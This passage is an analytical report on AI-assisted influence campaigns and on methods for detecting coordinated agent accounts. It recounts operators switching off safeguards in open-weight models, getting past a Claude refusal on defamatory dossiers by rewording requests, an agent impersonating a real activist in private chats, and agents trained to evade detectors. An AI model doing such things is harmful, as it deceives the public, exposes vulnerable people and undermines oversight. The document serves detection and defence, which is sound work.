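Investigators usually discover a real campaign when it is already under way, so they can rarely compare people who read an agent's posts with similar people who didn't, as researchers can in an experiment. Instead, they record how far the campaign's material has spread, often on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations, proposed in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution.

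### The Breakout Scale

The scale has six categories:

| Category | How far the material has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | Several platforms without breakout, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media outside social networks |
| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people who repeat it |
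| Six | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence |

"Breakout" means that people outside the campaign's own accounts and usual followers share its material. A campaign with accounts on five platforms therefore stays in Category Two if nobody outside that group shares its posts.

The scale measures how far a campaign spreads, not whether it persuades people. A celebrity who shares a fake post to mock it can raise a campaign to Category Five even if nobody believes the post, while an agent that persuades thirty people in private conversations would remain near the bottom of the scale.

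Small differences in how influence operations are rated may mean little. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine operations that used the company's Claude models, and rates eight of them. Anthropic put a Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, although it found no evidence that the videos had reached a wider audience. It put an operation aimed at Malaysia, which also used several platforms without reaching a wider audience, in Category Two.

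### Agents built on open-weight models

The strongest claims about autonomous campaigns come from a New York Times article of 18 September 2026, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), which also appeared as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026). Relying on US officials and security researchers who knew of the campaigns, the article describes state-backed campaigns by Iran and China and two others that investigators traced to private companies in Israel.

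The operators downloaded Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can run and modify, and in most cases switched off the safeguards against creating fake accounts or manipulating discussions. They used the models to build hundreds of agents. According to the officials, the agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts about politics and coordinated their messages. Although the results were still crude, the officials called it one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign.

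An operator's choice of model affects how much investigators can learn about a campaign. OpenAI and Anthropic can read requests to their models and ban the accounts behind them. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, told the Times that no company can shut down an open model running on private hardware. No company has logs of its use either, so investigators must rely on the campaign's public activity and what they can learn about the operators' own systems.

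Little is known about the Chinese campaign. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a summary of the Times report, says only that China experimented with the same basic approach.

IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group, ran one of the Israeli campaigns. It used the Chinese model DeepSeek to run accounts that commented on Israel's coming election. Some of their posts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him. Co-founder Maor Sellek said this was defensive research into how people could misuse poorly protected models, but conceded that the company should have told the platforms. Meta said it had removed most of the accounts linked to the operation.

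A US security official said that the agents created thousands of accounts, but Sellek said that IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts and gave agents control of them, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the Times report. He said that only about 1,000 of them worked. If he is right, people obtained the accounts, which was the step that most impressed the officials, and the agents only posted. He also said that the agents' comments, which were meant to boost engagement, were not very successful. Posting on both sides fits his description of a test, but it would also fit an attempt to inflame the debate or demonstrate a product to customers.

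### Two descriptions of one Iranian network

A month before the Times article, Meta published a short description of an Iranian network it had removed. It is almost certainly the same network, but Meta described AI as playing a much smaller role.

| | Frenkel and colleagues | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Not given separately; hundreds of agents across the campaigns | 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts |
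| Followers | Nearly 80,000 | About 79,400 |
| Personas | Ordinary Americans in major cities | Activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta |
| Material | Popular memes and anti-Republican views | Civic memes, anti-Republican views, immigration, Israel and the Palestinians |
| Contact with public figures | Tagged journalists and politicians in comments | Tagged journalists and politicians to propose working together on content |
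| Part played by AI | Agents created the accounts and handled every stage | Some of the content was AI-generated |

Both descriptions may be accurate. Meta sees what accounts do on its own platforms, where a post an agent wrote and published can look the same as one a person wrote with a chatbot's help. US officials may have had intelligence about the operators' computers. The officials' general statement also covers several countries and companies, so agents may have handled every stage in some of the campaigns but not in this one.

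A handful of people could run the network's 35 accounts by hand, so its size isn't evidence of automation. The claim that agents did everything comes from anonymous officials. Meta doesn't mention agents in its description of the network, which fits its wider view that threat actors were not yet using them extensively.

The Times article also cites Meta in support, quoting it as saying that AI is now "embedded within automated systems" that can produce and distribute content with minimal human intervention. Meta wrote more cautiously that recent developments "suggest a transition" to such systems, and it ended the sentence with "per unit of output". With that qualifier, a campaign may need almost no human work per post while people still choose its targets and messages. Meta's sentence also followed a description of an Israeli network, not the Iranian one.

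The network's Iranian origin and follower count are well supported, but its degree of autonomy is uncertain. Its effect is also unknown, because neither source measured whether anyone's politics changed, and many of the 79,400 followers may have come for the memes.

### The "Mother-Child" network

Meta described an Israeli for-hire network whose automated accounts used AI to write a fitting comment under each post. Meta thinks the network worked for several clients. Its main accounts posed as local news sources, religious organisations, activists and other civic groups. The operators called their tactic "Mother-Child", presumably because the main accounts were the mothers and the automated commenters were the children.

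The tactic takes very little coordination, because each child only has to respond to its mother's post and needs no information about what the other children are doing. Meta's description doesn't show that the children had memory or goals of their own, so they may have been ordinary bots with better text.

People seem to have kept control of the strategy. The network criticised candidates before France's 2026 municipal elections, spread anti-immigrant messages in Britain and Australia, attacked the governments of Iran and Angola, and published partisan content in Togo and Gabon. A small cluster also commented on New York's mayoral race. Such different aims make sense for a company with several customers, but not for agents pursuing their own shared goal.

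Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. The child accounts explain little of the network's Instagram following of 248,000, because even if all 1,044 accounts had followed the mother accounts, they would have made up less than half a percent of it. The network spent only about $100 on advertising, so most of the other followers were either real users who found the accounts unaided or followers the operators bought elsewhere, but Meta doesn't say how many were real.

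### Shared memory instead of meetings

Anthropic's clearest example of coordination through software is a network that supported the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, or MEK, an opposition group in exile. At least four of the people involved worked for media outlets of the group's political front. They used separate accounts and showed no visible signs of coordination, but all of them worked with the same Claude-based agent, named "Viktor":

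1. Each member had a workspace on the agent's platform, with its own long-term memory files.
2. Members added instructions to these files, such as approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts.
3. One member loaded the MEK's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for others to reuse.
4. The agent drew on the files in later sessions, so it could keep producing material without a person directing each session.

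Anthropic found the same playbook in every workspace. In its overview of such operations, it writes that people producing content from central files never needed to coordinate with or even know of one another. A new member could follow the group's line from the first day because the agent already had it.

This is a real example of the shared memory file discussed earlier among the hard cases. The coordination was explicit because the files contained instructions as well as a log of past posts. But two workspaces could have produced similar posts because someone had copied the same playbook into both. The doctrine file is better evidence of dependence, since it let one member's decision change what the agent wrote for others.

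With the files, the members who produced content may have had little need to talk to one another, but people above them still decided what the network published. A committee approved material, correctors passed drafts to managers, and members referred to their contracts and to the MEK's leadership. Anthropic thinks central direction was likely but could not confirm how much there was.

The agent impersonated a real activist. It read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to learn his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know an AI was involved. The operators also analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran, and sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts.

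Anthropic put the operation in Category Two because the network's own media and accounts distributed its material. That rating doesn't reflect the most worrying part of the operation, which was its conversations with real people. A false headline may be more convincing from a trusted friend than on a stranger's page, and people in Iran can face arrest for what they tell an opposition group. Anthropic has no measure of whether the conversations changed anyone's mind.

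### Seventy news sites from one agency

Anthropic traced a publishing operation to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The operation ran about 70 invented news sites, each with a matching account on X, and more than 250 other accounts that commented on the sites' stories. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

Software sent Claude requests in a fixed format, and Claude returned ready-to-publish articles with links to other pages on the site. The bylines named invented reporters. Some articles were new, but many were real journalists' stories with a political slant added. The software could turn one story into versions with opposite slants for different countries.

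The publishing system coordinated the sites. On 11 September 2025, they published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. All the sites ran from one deployment, so a single instruction could have produced all the articles. Anthropic's description does not establish that the sites had separate agents reacting to one another.

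People appear to have decided whom to support, probably according to who was paying. Anthropic suspects that the network had a customer with an interest in the Congo conflict. The sites usually favoured the Congolese government's position, and in the first few weeks most of the fake personas that followed the network's X accounts had ties to the country. But the 318 articles about Congo were less than 4% of the total, so this customer, if there was one, can't explain most of the output. Anthropic found no evidence that a government directed the work.

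Most of the articles drew little visible engagement, and Anthropic rated the operation Category Two. Anthropic attributes this partly to stopping the operation before it could build an audience. However, the sites were already publishing in September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December onwards, so the sites had at least eleven weeks to find readers.

The operators may have wanted more than visible engagement. They also designed the articles to raise the sites' search rankings, which could lead chatbots to repeat the claims to people who never visited the sites.

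### A platform for Malaysian elections

In the Malaysian case, Claude mainly helped to build the machinery. Anthropic linked the operation to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to a platform for political campaigns. The company's own documents advertised a "military-grade" system. With Claude's help, its developers built:

- **a targeting system** that combined census data with millions of voter records to find divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies;
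- **a control panel** for about 1,000 fake accounts on X, which made the accounts look established before using them;
- **a news site**, Malaysia Pulse, which rewrote real reporting and republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned media without naming their origin.

The operators also used Claude to work on dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. Claude refused some of these requests. In one case it identified a document as material for political defamation, and the operators then negotiated milder wording and continued. A person had to notice each refusal and find a way around it, which would not be necessary with an open-weight model whose safeguards were turned off.

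The control panel let its user choose how many artificial views a target should receive. One request sought a million views for the account of Malaysia's prime minister, and the panel recorded figures in the millions for a senior official. Anthropic could not verify these figures, and even if accurate, they would be little evidence of real readership, since a million views on X would have cost about €64 at the price Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid in late 2025.

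Anthropic rated this campaign Category Two as well. The company behind it also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. It made its claims about its reach as part of a sales pitch, which is a reason to distrust such figures from any firm that sells influence.

### The other operations in Anthropic's report

The six remaining cases range from a single marketer to state broadcasters. The attributions are Anthropic's.

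| Operation | What Claude did | What people did | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts, posts, staff contracts and forged documents | Chose the topics and talking points | Daily FM radio, Telegram and local news; Category Four |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Wrote and translated articles, captions and voiceovers | Chose the sources and ran the outlets | State websites, Telegram and broadcasts; no rating |
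| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Wrote campaign plans, manuals, personas and messages | Set the doctrine and distributed the material | More than 100 channels on Iranian platforms; Category Three |
| One supporter of the Awami League in Bangladesh | Invented news in fixed batches | Wrote the program and chose the party's opponents as targets | Videos on three platforms; Category Three |
| One marketer in Kenya | Wrote political posts in batches of 50 | Supplied the topics, arguments and hashtags | One platform; Category One |
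| UAE officials' campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Wrote reports, testimony and profiles from a standing doctrine file | Chose the targets and paid for about 300 fake influencer accounts | Several platforms; Category Three |

Production in the Bangladeshi case came closest to running unattended. Each batch contained 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. Other software turned the stories into videos and scheduled them on YouTube, sometimes months ahead. Although the operation was highly automated, this fixed schedule meant it couldn't respond to its audience, which is a defining feature of a swarm.

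The reach of the UAE operation is less clear than its rating suggests. Its operator had Claude write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic states in its overview that someone delivered ghost-written testimony in a live session, but says in its account of the case that it cannot confirm whether the testimony reached its intended audience.

### From writing posts to running campaigns

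A year earlier, most published cases involved using AI to write. In June 2025, GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reported that OpenAI had stopped several covert operations that used its models. Nimmo, who by then worked for OpenAI, said that one of the operations had also produced what looked like marketing material boasting of its fake social media campaigns.

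Anthropic's first threat report, in March 2025, described a commercial "influence-as-a-service" network in which Claude wrote for about a hundred fake accounts, each with its own political persona, and also decided when they should like, share or comment on real users' posts. People still chose the clients and the political aims. The MEK network added lasting memory that several people could use, and the Malaysian platform added targeting and account management. If the officials quoted in the Times are right, the Iranian campaign also had AI create accounts.

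Not every operator has moved beyond the older use of AI to write content. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that OpenAI banned. According to BreezyScroll, the operators used ChatGPT to write about subjects such as tariffs, AI regulation and data centres, and their campaigns gained little traction.

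Even an elaborate set of personas may achieve little, as one Russian operation shows. Its International Burke Institute posed as a think tank in Israel and claimed well-known scholars as experts. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 34 of the 36 articles that investigators checked under these experts' names were copied from elsewhere. Meta found that the network had also invented analysts and journalists, with AI-generated photographs and videos that showed the same faces. The network spent about $6,400 on advertising, at least $16 per follower, but only about 200 accounts followed its Facebook Pages and another 200 followed it on Instagram.

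Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* reports that Russian and Chinese inauthentic accounts on X halved their posting between 2024 and 2026. The number of active accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, and the company, a US contractor, saw no wide use of agents to create new ones. It concluded that the operators were probably using AI to improve their content. However, its figures cover only accounts it recognised as inauthentic, so they would miss any agents that passed as genuine users.

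### Automated production, human strategy

Across these cases, software now does much of the production work, including writing and translating articles, varying comments, inventing biographies, scheduling posts and building the tools that manage accounts. People still mostly decide whom to attack, which side to support, who pays and where to publish. Even the most independent agent, the MEK network's "Viktor", worked under a committee.

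Reach seems to depend more on distribution than on automation. Anthropic found that most of the material drew little or no genuine engagement, and that it reached its widest real audiences through state media. The Central African operation earned the highest rating because it had a radio station, which Anthropic says the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created in 2017. Claude helped fill the station's airtime, but the station already had listeners. Schroeder and colleagues note that radio was the most widely used news source across 38 African countries surveyed in 2024 and 2025, so a single script read on air there may reach more people than a thousand accounts on X.

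AI-written material can draw few views even when state media publish it. One of the few published items that Anthropic could match to Claude's output, a post on a Sputnik Moldova Telegram channel, had about 2,000 views. Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' total output Claude had helped to write. An outlet's potential audience is therefore a poor estimate of how many people its AI-written material reached.

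Meta's figures suggest a similar role for existing methods. A network run from France and Spain, probably for Russian clients, had 8 Facebook accounts, 24 Pages and 6 Instagram accounts, but about 184,200 accounts followed its Pages. Its operators spent about $21,400 on advertising and attracted followers with patriotic posts before adding political content. Like every network in Meta's report, it used some generative AI, but Meta doesn't describe it as automated. The Burke network had more elaborate synthetic personas but about a thousandth as many followers on its Pages.

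Better production may still matter once an operation has an audience. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, with no detectable loss of credibility in a survey experiment. This suggests that AI can save labour without making the articles less credible. The study doesn't show that the campaign changed readers' political opinions, and *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) also treats the effect on public opinion as an open question.

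### Whether autonomous swarms are already at work

The campaigns described here fit the judgement that Schroeder and colleagues reached a few weeks after the Times article, that no clear evidence shows fully autonomous swarms at work at scale. Some come closer to being exceptions than others:

- **The French agency** had scale, but its sites published to a fixed format and Anthropic doesn't describe agents that adapted to readers.
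- **The MEK network** had a shared agent with lasting memory, but people reviewed and directed its work.
- **The Iranian network in the Times report** may have had agents at every stage, but the part that Meta removed had only 35 accounts.
- **IntelEye** combined autonomous posting with about 1,000 working accounts. It is the nearest to a counterexample, but by the company's account it was a test, and most of the accounts it bought never worked.

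The judgement is narrow, because a campaign can be dangerous at the third level of Schroeder and colleagues' ladder, where agents adapt their messages and coordinate across accounts while people set the aims. IntelEye may have reached that level, and so may the Iranian network if the officials are right.

All of this evidence comes from campaigns that someone discovered. Anthropic sees what people do with Claude, OpenAI sees what they do with ChatGPT, and Meta sees accounts on its own platforms, where it says detection based on behaviour still works. An operator who runs an open-weight model privately and posts outside Meta's platforms may go unnoticed by all three companies. The most autonomous campaigns are the most likely to use open-weight models, since they need a model that doesn't refuse and that no developer can switch off.

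The known cases may understate or overstate how many people these campaigns typically reach. Careless operators are easier to catch, and a developer may stop them before they build an audience. But a campaign that reaches millions attracts journalists and investigators, while many failures probably go unnoticed. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable and new rather than typical.

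Adding the published cases together can also count the same campaign more than once. OpenAI and Meta both describe the Burke network, and Meta and the Times probably describe the same Iranian one. Companies also share leads, and Anthropic found its Kenyan case through a tip from OpenAI. The number of reports can therefore rise because companies share more information, even if the number of campaigns stays the same.

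## How coordinated agents are detected

The campaigns described so far include only those that someone detected. Agents can avoid the repetition that reveals scripted botnets, so investigators compare accounts and look for actions that match more often than they would by chance.

### Why single posts and accounts reveal little

An AI agent's comment against a bus lane can be exactly what a real shopkeeper would write. Even proof that a language model wrote the comment would be weak evidence that no real person was behind it, since many people use chatbots to help them write.

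Judging whole accounts is not much easier. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) tested Botometer, a tool that scores Twitter accounts on more than 1,000 features, on a botnet that posted text from a language model. Botometer, which was trained before ChatGPT came out, rated the accounts as human-like. A newer classifier can learn the style of a particular model. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) trained one on posts from real Telegram channels and on imitations by Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model. Given a real post and an imitation, it would rank the imitation as more machine-like about 96% of the time. But it was trained on that model's output, so its accuracy may not hold if an operator switches to another model.

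Coordinated agents are also hard to detect when they are rare, because even an accurate test can flag more ordinary accounts than agents. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 1,000 are coordinated agents, and a test catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts. The test would flag 950 agents and 9,990 other accounts, so only about 9% of the flagged accounts would be agents.

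| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 coordinated agents | 950 | 50 |
| 999,000 other accounts | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged accounts, or 8.7%, are agents. Banning every flagged account would remove more than ten other users for each agent. For half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.095%, or one account in 1,050.

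*Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) explains why groups of bots are easier to detect than individual bots. An operator can make each bot look ordinary, but the bots have most of their effect by acting together, which makes the group's behavior unusually consistent.

### Building a coordination network

A coordination network is a graph that links accounts whose recorded actions match more often than chance would explain. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, built such networks from about 19 million posts in nine Twitter datasets. Each dataset combined accounts from a known influence operation with ordinary accounts that had posted on related topics at similar dates. The general procedure is as follows:

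1. **Choose the traces.** A trace is any recorded action that accounts can have in common, such as a link, a posting time, a phrase or a target. Silva and colleagues used re-shared posts, hashtags and links.
2. **Measure similarity.** Software lists what each account shared and calculates how far any two lists overlap, giving more weight to rare items.
3. **Compare with chance.** The software shuffles the items among the accounts many times, while each account stays as active and each item as popular as before. This shows how similar two accounts of that kind would be if they had nothing to do with each other.
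4. **Keep the surprising links.** The analyst joins two accounts only if their similarity is well above what the shuffling produced.
5. **Read off the clusters.** Groups with many links among themselves and few to anyone else are candidates for a closer look.

In the second step, an item that n of N accounts used gets the weight

ln(1 + N / n)

Among 10,000 accounts, a link that 5,000 of them shared has a weight of 1.1, and a link that only ten shared has a weight of 6.9. Multiplying each weight by the number of times an account used the item gives a list of numbers, x for one account and y for another. Their similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

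similarity = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

It is 0 if the accounts have no item in common and 1 if they used the same items in the same proportions.

The third step is needed because accounts can look similar by chance. In data on a Cuban operation, Silva and colleagues found two pairs of accounts with almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74, which a fixed cut-off would have treated alike. Similarity that high would arise by chance less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair, because busy accounts use so many popular hashtags that their lists overlap anyway.

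Silva and colleagues ranked accounts by suspicion instead of extracting clusters, giving each account a score that combined the evidence from all its partners. The AUC, a common measure of such rankings, is the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The best version of the method averaged about 0.75. It reached 1.0 for a Venezuelan operation and 0.97 for the Cuban one, but only 0.34 for one of the Iranian operations, where ordinary users looked more coordinated than the campaign accounts.

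These figures leave out accounts with too little activity to compare, which were about half of the operations' accounts and 91% of those in one Iranian dataset. This kind of network can't reveal agents that rarely share anything.

Agents that work closely together leave more evidence of coordination. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, campaigners that knew their teammates re-shared more of the same posts. Knowing their teammates helped the campaign, but the overlap in posts would also make it easier for an investigator to detect.

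### How many pairs match by chance

Comparing accounts in pairs makes the numbers much larger. A million accounts form

1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2 ≈ 5 × 10¹¹ pairs

or about 500 billion. Suppose that two unrelated accounts have a 1% chance of matching on a given trace, for example by sharing the same link within an hour. Five billion pairs would then match by accident. If the analyst requires matches on five traces and the coincidences are independent, the chance falls to 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, and about 50 false pairs remain.

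Fifty false pairs are manageable, and they would be scattered across the platform, so they would rarely form a cluster. A thousand agents in one group form 499,500 pairs. Even if only 1% of those matched on all five traces, that would be about 5,000 pairs, a hundred times the number of false ones.

But coincidences among real people are rarely independent. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that viral trends, memes and hashtag cascades align people's behaviour without any deliberate strategy. Suppose 32,000 of the million users closely follow the same war and read the same reports at the same hours, so any two of them have a 50% chance of matching on each trace. These users form about 512 million pairs.

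| Matches required | False pairs if all million accounts behave independently | False pairs among the 32,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 billion | 256 million |
| 2 | 50 million | 128 million |
| 3 | 500,000 | 64 million |
| 4 | 5,000 | 32 million |
| 5 | 50 | 16 million |

The 16 million false pairs also form one dense cluster, which is the pattern the analyst is looking for. The analyst would have to require 23 matches instead of five to reduce the false pairs to about 60.

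The remedy is to compare similar accounts, for example by asking whether two accounts match each other more often than other accounts that follow the same war. The shuffling method in Silva and colleagues' study controls for activity and popularity, but not for topics, communities or time, and they acknowledge that some of the overlap it finds may reflect shared interests. They also multiply the evidence from re-shares, hashtags and links, although these are not independent, so the result can rank accounts but is not the probability that an account is innocent. The rule that Mukherjee and colleagues applied to Moltbook, at least five agents acting on one post within ten minutes, does not account for how often this would happen by chance.

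### Tests on campaigns written by language models

To test a detector, researchers need to know which accounts belong to a campaign. They usually rely on accounts a platform has removed, which favours detectors that resemble the platform's own. Antonakaki and Ioannidis avoided this bias by adding invented campaigns to a real archive of about 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels, most of them in English or Russian and many about the wars in Gaza and Iran. They posted nothing to Telegram itself.

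Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. A language model gave each channel the voice of a real one and wrote ten ordinary posts a day as cover. In most versions, each channel also published four posts a day that pushed a fictional claim. The table gives the AUC of five detectors on campaigns that suited them and others that did not.

| What the detector compares | Campaign that suits it | AUC | Campaign that does not | AUC |
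|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Reworded posts | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting times | All within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Links | Same link in every post | 1.00 | No links | About chance |
| Overlap in wording | Reworded claims about a named organisation | 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims with no names | 0.74–0.80 |
| Meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vague post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

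The detector that compared the meaning of posts did best by a wide margin. It converted each post into a list of numbers, and posts with similar meanings had similar lists, even in different languages. It therefore found campaigns with half their channels in Russian and half in English as easily as campaigns in one language.

The method was weak at detecting quiet campaigns, more so than its AUC of 0.87 or 0.94 suggests. An analyst who checked the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious would have found at most one from the campaign, because the real channels that most resembled one another ranked higher.

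Even with the louder campaigns, the rarity of agents would lead to many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 80% of the campaign's channels, the detector wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of the real ones. At those rates, a detector on the platform with a million accounts would find 800 of the agents and wrongly flag up to about 3,000 other users.

The false alarms also fell unevenly. In the hardest quiet campaign, the same 80% threshold flagged 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels and 29% of channels that collect open-source intelligence, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. A different detector, which compared wording, flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the war between Iran and Israel. Channels that relay the same news agencies look coordinated because their output is alike. A platform that lowered its threshold to catch quiet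 campaigns could end up punishing particular political communities. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend treating coordination as a sign of risk that calls for human review, not as proof of bad intent.

The planted channels had only two weeks of history and did not react to detection. Real operators often use older accounts and can change their methods, so the detectors may work less well against them than they did in this test.

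### When everyone writes with the same model

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran the test in a simulation where language models played 100 of the ordinary channels as well, and every detector failed. The detector that compared meaning had identified a reworded campaign perfectly in the real archive, but its AUC for the same kind of campaign in the simulation was only about 0.6. At the threshold that caught 80% of the campaign, it flagged more than half of the ordinary channels.

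The detector failed partly because campaign posts made up a smaller share of each channel's output in the simulation. The main cause was probably that the ordinary simulated channels were too similar to one another for a campaign to stand out. They all reacted to the same headlines in the style of the same model, and by the detector's measure they were about 40 times more alike than the real ones.

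This kind of detector may also fail outside simulations. Language models write most of the text on Moltbook, so ordinary agents there may resemble one another too closely to be told apart from coordinated ones. Posts on platforms for people could also become more alike as more users let chatbots write them.

A successful campaign can also make detection harder. When the simulated ordinary channels could see the campaign's posts, some began to repeat its claims in their own words, and the detector then wrongly flagged several of them. Content alone can't distinguish the accounts running a campaign from the people it has persuaded. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest adding evidence such as an account's history and the direction in which a claim travelled.

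### New operators, later periods and agents that adapt

Detectors are trained on past campaigns but used to find new ones. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) measured how much accuracy they lose on new campaigns. It used 20 campaigns that Twitter disclosed between October 2018 and February 2021, training detectors on 12 and testing them on the other eight.

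They also built software agents that imitated the campaigns' behaviour and learned to avoid detection. A small model chose the emotion, type and timing of each post, and a language model wrote the text. The table shows F1, a score that combines the share of campaign accounts a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right. Flagging accounts by coin toss would score about 0.5 here.

| Detector | Same campaigns as in training | Known operator, later period | New operator | New operator, later period | Agents with practice in evasion |
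|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of each account's posts | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Network of similar accounts | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Network plus language model | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Tian and Rizoiu's detector | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The four detectors perform similarly on familiar campaigns. When the operator is new, the detector that reads one account's text at a time does little better than chance, while the two that compare accounts keep most of their accuracy. This is the best direct evidence that links between accounts are a more durable signal than the text of any one account.

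Detectors also perform worse as their training data ages. When Tian and Rizoiu trained a conventional version of their detector on campaigns from 2018 and 2019 and tested it on 2021, it scored 0.55, compared with 0.74 when the training data included 2020. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that many evaluations hide this loss by splitting one dataset at random, so the detector trains on the same periods and communities it is tested on. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns* (2026) concludes that detectors trained on labelled examples cannot find new operations. It proposes looking for unusual accounts without such examples.

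Tian and Rizoiu's own detector missed 15% of adaptive agents, while the conventional version missed 43%. Their detector did better because it trained against agents that were learning to evade it. Some of that advantage came from testing it on agents of the same design as those it had trained against. When the researchers stopped updating the detector and trained new agents against it, it missed 18% to 23% of them.

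These scores all come from test sets with equal numbers of campaign and ordinary accounts. In the test against adaptive agents, the detector also wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary accounts. On the platform with a million accounts, it would catch about 850 of the 1,000 agents but also flag 99,900 other users, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. A detector like this can help a platform choose which accounts to examine, but it is not accurate enough to be the only basis for a ban.

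A campaign that evades detection should also reach fewer people, though. Agents that learned only to attract engagement became easier to catch, because they took up the rapid, emotional re-sharing that had led Twitter to catch earlier campaigns. A fixed detector's score against them rose from 0.73 to 0.92. Agents that learned to attract engagement before they learned to evade still kept some of their advantage in engagement. Engagement was predicted by a model rather than measured in real people.

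Many real operators have not yet had to make this choice. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) found campaigns that still relied on copied text and concentrated re-sharing, which the simplest detectors can catch. We can't tell from the known cases how many operators have moved on to subtler methods, because simple detectors would miss them.

### Simulated campaigns with known members

A simulation can supply what real platforms lack, a complete record of who belonged to the campaign and what they did. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, built one for influence campaigns on top of OASIS, the simulator that Ren and colleagues had used. It has three kinds of participants:

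- **Civilians** are ordinary simulated users, each with a persona and a place in the network of followers.
- **Operators** run the campaign through public accounts.
- **A manager** never posts, but reviews the campaign's progress and sends private guidance to the operators.

A campaign passes through ten phases, from studying the audience and preparing accounts to spreading the message, adapting and evaluating the result. The software records every action, who saw the resulting post and any change in that person's simulated opinion. It also runs the same population without operators or a manager as a baseline.

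Each main experiment had 10,000 civilians and 1,000 operators, and the researchers repeated it 13 times with and without the campaign. One larger run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators showed that the software could handle that scale. On a 0-to-10 scale, the campaigns raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by about 0.13 points each and lowered trust in public institutions by about 0.34 points.

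These shifts don't show that such a campaign would persuade people. Another language model rated how persuasive each post was, and a fixed formula multiplied that rating by factors such as the civilian's trust in the source. The researchers chose the formula, so their assumptions largely determined how far opinions could move. Olejnik and colleagues say that the results do not estimate real-world persuasion and may depend on the model, which was Gemma 4 31B in the main runs.

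IO Factory could provide data for testing detectors, but Olejnik and colleagues did not test one on it. Anyone who does will have to allow for how common the campaign's accounts are. Operators made up 9% of all accounts in the main runs, compared with 0.1% in the earlier example. At 9%, the same test, which catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of other accounts, would produce about 100 false flags for every 950 correct ones, so about 90% of its flags would be right instead of 8.7%.

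In IO Factory, as in TeleTwin, one model wrote for both the campaign and the public. The resulting uniformity made detectors fail in TeleTwin, and it could make IO Factory's campaigns harder to find than campaigns among real people. But the campaigns may also be too easy to find in another respect, because IO Factory's own score for coordinated posting was 1.000 in every main run. Researchers should check how closely the ordinary accounts resemble real ones before trusting a detector's results on this data.

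### Who can see what

Different investigators see different parts of a campaign.

| Investigator | Can see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Devices, sign-up details, exact timing, advertising payments | The agents' instructions, activity on other platforms |
| Model provider | Prompts, the model's replies, memory files that the software sends to the model | Who read the posts, work done with other companies' models |
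| Outside researcher | Public posts, shares and links, often on several platforms | Devices, private messages, prompts |

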